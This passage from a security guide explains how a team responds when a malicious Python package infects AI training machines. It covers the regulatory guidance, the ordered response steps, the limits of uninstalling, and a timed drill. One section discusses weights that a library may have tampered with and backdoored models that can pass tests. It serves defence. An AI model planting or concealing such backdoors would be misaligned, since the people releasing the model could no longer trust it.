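Official guidance covers most of these controls but leaves the details to each team. NIST, the US standards institute, has a general framework for secure software development, which *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends to AI. Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries issued joint advice in March 2026, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed what an SBOM for an AI system should contain. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, unlike the other three, is law.

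| Document | What it asks for | Does it bind? | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile (Booth and colleagues) | Separate environments, protected weights, checks on outside components, criteria for withdrawing a model | No, companies can choose to follow it | How to do any of this; it has no implementation examples |
| Joint guidance (NCSC-NZ) | SBOMs, a response plan for the AI supply chain, a registry of verified models, repeated performance tests | No | Priorities, deadlines and methods |
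| SBOM for AI (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group) | Hashes of models and datasets, and lists of libraries, frameworks and runtime environments | No | How to link a model to the job that trained it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Incident reports now; an SBOM and checks on third-party components later | Yes, for manufacturers selling digital products in the EU | When a compromised training system counts as a product incident |

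The NIST profile is the most useful of the four for planning a response. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build each model, and deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. But they give provenance tracking only medium priority and archiving low priority. A team needs both practices to identify which models a malicious library could have changed, so it should give them higher priority. The profile does not cover deploying or operating AI systems.

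NCSC-NZ's guidance has about a page on software libraries, most of it ordinary advice such as scanning packages and applying patches. The guidance is more specific about models.

The G7 proposal has seven groups of entries, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. It includes entries for a model's hash, its dependencies and the date of its last update, but no separate entry for the image or job used to train it. A team should add both, because otherwise it cannot easily trace a malicious package to the affected models. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM is not enough unless the team connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

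The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws in their products since September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within one month after the 72-hour notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

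Most of the Act's other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). One is including an SBOM in the product's technical documentation. Manufacturers must also ensure that third-party components do not weaken the product's security, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

The Act does not cover every AI company. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, explains that some online services fall under it only if they support the functions of a digital product. The Act generally does not cover code that people share publicly without commercial intent.

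It is harder to say whether a compromised training cluster requires a report. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, reads the Act as covering incidents in development environments only if they compromise, or could compromise, products in use. A malicious library with write access to weights that later shipped could have altered them, even if nobody finds a change. The European Commission's guidance is more than 80 pages long and is not binding, so a team that sells in the EU should ask a lawyer about this before an incident, because it will have little time afterwards.

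### The response, in order

1. **Stop installations.** Block the malicious version at the private index, and pause automated builds and update bots. Also stop publishing the team's own packages and images, in case they contain it.
2. **Search inventories and caches.** Look for the version in SBOMs, build logs, the private index, installer caches and laptops. Use the scheduler's records to find every job and machine that ran an affected image.
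3. **Isolate the machines.** Cut their network access before shutting anything down, then copy the disks and, if possible, the memory.
4. **Revoke credentials.** Work from a clean machine and start with the credentials that can do the most damage, such as publishing rights and cloud administrator keys. Remove the permissions behind any tokens that cannot be revoked directly. Try each old credential to confirm that it fails, and search the provider's logs for earlier misuse.
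5. **Rebuild.** Use base images and lock files from before the malicious upload, and build without caches. Reinstall the affected machines, and put new credentials only on clean ones.
6. **Check weights and data.** List everything the affected jobs have written since the exposure began, and keep it away from other jobs until somebody has checked it.

Several people can work on different steps at once. If isolating the machines takes more than a few minutes, someone should already be revoking the most powerful credentials. The person in charge should record when the team became aware of the incident, because legal deadlines may run from that moment.

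The search is easy to get wrong. LiteLLM advised users in March to check their version with `pip show litellm`. This command starts Python, so in an environment with version 1.82.8 it would have run the malware again. It is safer to mount a copy of the disk on a clean machine and search the files:

```
find /mnt/suspect \( -name "litellm_init.pth" \
  -o -name "litellm-1.82.[78].dist-info" \)
```

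LiteLLM's page also suggested looking for the startup hook in the `site-packages` folder of one Python version. That check would miss copies in virtual environments, the separate package folders that most projects use.

LiteLLM also published user-contributed scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs, but these can wrongly report that nothing is affected. By default, they check builds from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the day they are run, although LiteLLM told people who had installed the package as late as 16:00 to check. They treat a log they cannot open as having no match. They find `litellm-1.82.8`, the form pip prints, but miss `litellm==1.82.8`, the form uv prints. A team should test any such script on a log known to contain the package, and count unreadable logs as unresolved.

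Current images can look clean even if an earlier version was infected. HackerNoon (2026) notes that an image may contain an old layer in which a build installed the package before a later step removed it. It also recommends searching network logs for the attackers' addresses. A match is strong evidence of theft, but the absence of a match proves little if the logs are incomplete.

HackerNoon's first step is to kill affected containers and scale Kubernetes services down to zero. This stops the malware quickly, but it destroys what was in memory and may delete files that investigators need. Cutting the network first usually protects against theft just as well. If the malware is deleting files, stopping it at once matters more than keeping the evidence.

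HackerNoon and LiteLLM disagree about what to install afterwards. HackerNoon advises against returning to an older version, but it also recommends a competing service. LiteLLM, which had compared its older releases with their source code, suggested version 1.82.6 or earlier. An older version is a reasonable choice if its hash matches a lock file from before the attack and the team installs it on a clean machine.

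### Why uninstalling the package is not enough

`pip uninstall` deletes the files that pip recorded when it installed the package, but it does not stop programs that are already running. OpenSourceMalware found that the `agent-framework` malware collected credentials in a separate background process. That process could have kept running after somebody uninstalled the package.

It also leaves behind any files the malware created elsewhere, such as the background service from the March attack on LiteLLM. The `agent-framework` malware created nothing similar, but a team will rarely know this in the first hours.

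The package can also come back, because installer caches, image layers and the private index may still hold copies. A rebuild that uses one of these copies reinstalls the malware on a cleaned machine.

Uninstalling malware does not undo what it has already done. Stolen keys keep working until someone revokes them, and altered data and weights stay altered.

### Checking models trained during an exposure

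No official document gives a tested procedure for deciding whether a malicious library changed a model. NCSC-NZ says changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing, and Rahaman and colleagues showed that a backdoored model can pass several specialised tests. Replacing suspect weights is therefore usually better than trying to prove them clean.

The team first has to establish the period of exposure, which starts when the first affected job starts Python and ends when the team isolates the last affected machine. The start may be hours before the public warning. The storage service's logs are a better guide to what a job wrote than file dates, which malware can change. The list of possibly compromised outputs should include processed datasets, tokenizers (which split text into pieces for a model), test results and any models since built from the suspect weights.

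| Item | Check | Action if it fails or no check exists |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or dataset that should not have changed | Compare its hash with one recorded before the exposure | Restore the earlier copy |
| Dataset created during the exposure | Create it again on a clean machine and compare | Use the new copy |
| Checkpoint saved during the exposure | No reliable check | Return to the last earlier checkpoint |
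| Test results from an affected machine | Repeat the test on a clean machine | Discard the old results |

Hashes cannot show whether a new checkpoint has been tampered with, because training changes the weights and nobody knows what the correct hash would be. If the checkpoint is a pickle file, a malicious library could also have added code to it, and loading it could reinfect a rebuilt machine.

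Repeating the lost training is often cheap compared with an investigation. Seven hours on 64 GPUs is 448 GPU-hours, or about $1,340 at an assumed price of $3 each. The same seven hours on 5,000 GPUs would cost $105,000, and a team may want better evidence before spending that much. Booth and colleagues accept that the response should account for the time and expense of rebuilding a model.

This decision depends partly on what the malware could do. If analysts have read all of its code and it only steals credentials, tampering with weights is unlikely. They can't conclude this if the malware could download further instructions, as it could in both LiteLLM attacks, because they can then see only part of what it may have done from the code in the package. In that case, a team that plans to release the model should go back to an earlier checkpoint even if the cost is high.

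If no earlier checkpoint exists, the team can repeat a sample of training steps in a clean runtime and compare the results. It can also test the suspect model against an older one, using test data from a copy that the affected machines could not change. NCSC-NZ notes that corrupted reference data would make such a comparison invalid. It also suggests fine-tuning a model or pruning it (removing some of its weights) to disrupt hidden malware, though this often reduces performance somewhat. None of these measures rules out a well-hidden backdoor. A model that passes may be acceptable for internal experiments but is a poor choice for public release.

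### A drill with 40 images and a nightly build

A team can rehearse a compromise with a harmless package that writes a line to a log whenever Python starts. One person secretly adds it to a few images, and the others have to find it and carry out every step of the response, using test credentials.

Suppose a team has 30 training machines and 40 images, which it rebuilds every night at 02:00 UTC on temporary machines. At 23:00 an attacker hijacks a fictional package, `quickbatch`, and publishes version 4.2.1. Nine images contain `quickbatch`. Six use an older version from a lock file, but the other three install 4.2.1 because somebody exempted the package from the cooldown months ago and forgot. The first affected job starts at 02:30. When a public warning reaches the team at 09:00, 14 affected jobs have run on five machines, including two long training runs.

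Good inventories include an SBOM for every image and a scheduler record of each job's image digest, machine and credentials. With these, the team doesn't have to rely on people's memories or on image tags, which can be moved to different images.

| Time (UTC) | With good inventories | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Blocks version 4.2.1 and pauses the nightly build | Does the same |
| 09:15 | Finds the three images, 14 jobs and five machines | Two people start opening the 40 images, at 15 minutes each |
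| 09:30 | Isolates the five machines and starts copying their disks | Does not know which machines to isolate |
| 10:30 | Has revoked the nine credentials those jobs and builds could use | Has checked ten images and found one infected |
| 13:00 | Has rebuilt the three images without caches | Has checked 30 images |
| 14:00 | Restarts both training runs on reinstalled machines, from checkpoints saved before 02:30 | Still checking |
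| 14:15 | Continues checking data written since 02:30 | Finishes the search but cannot tell which jobs used the three images |
| 14:30 | | Isolates all 30 machines |
| 18:30 | | Has replaced all 70 of the team's credentials |
| 22:30 | | Restarts all 12 current training runs from checkpoints saved before 02:30 |

The first team's two training runs end up 11.5 hours behind. The second team's 12 runs each end up 20 hours behind, although ten of them never used the malicious package. If the second team had isolated all 30 machines at 09:30, the malware would have had five fewer hours on the network, but all training would have stopped before anyone knew whether an infected image existed. A team without inventories should probably isolate its machines anyway if they can reach valuable weights or customers' data.

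Inventories also halve the time that stolen credentials remain useful, from 16 hours to eight, but eight hours is still long enough for serious damage. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen keys about four and a half hours after the upload. At that speed, measured from the first affected job, an attacker would be using this team's keys by 07:00, two hours before the warning. Searching faster after the warning would not prevent this. The team would have needed keys with very few permissions, limits on outbound connections, or a regular review that removed the forgotten exemption.
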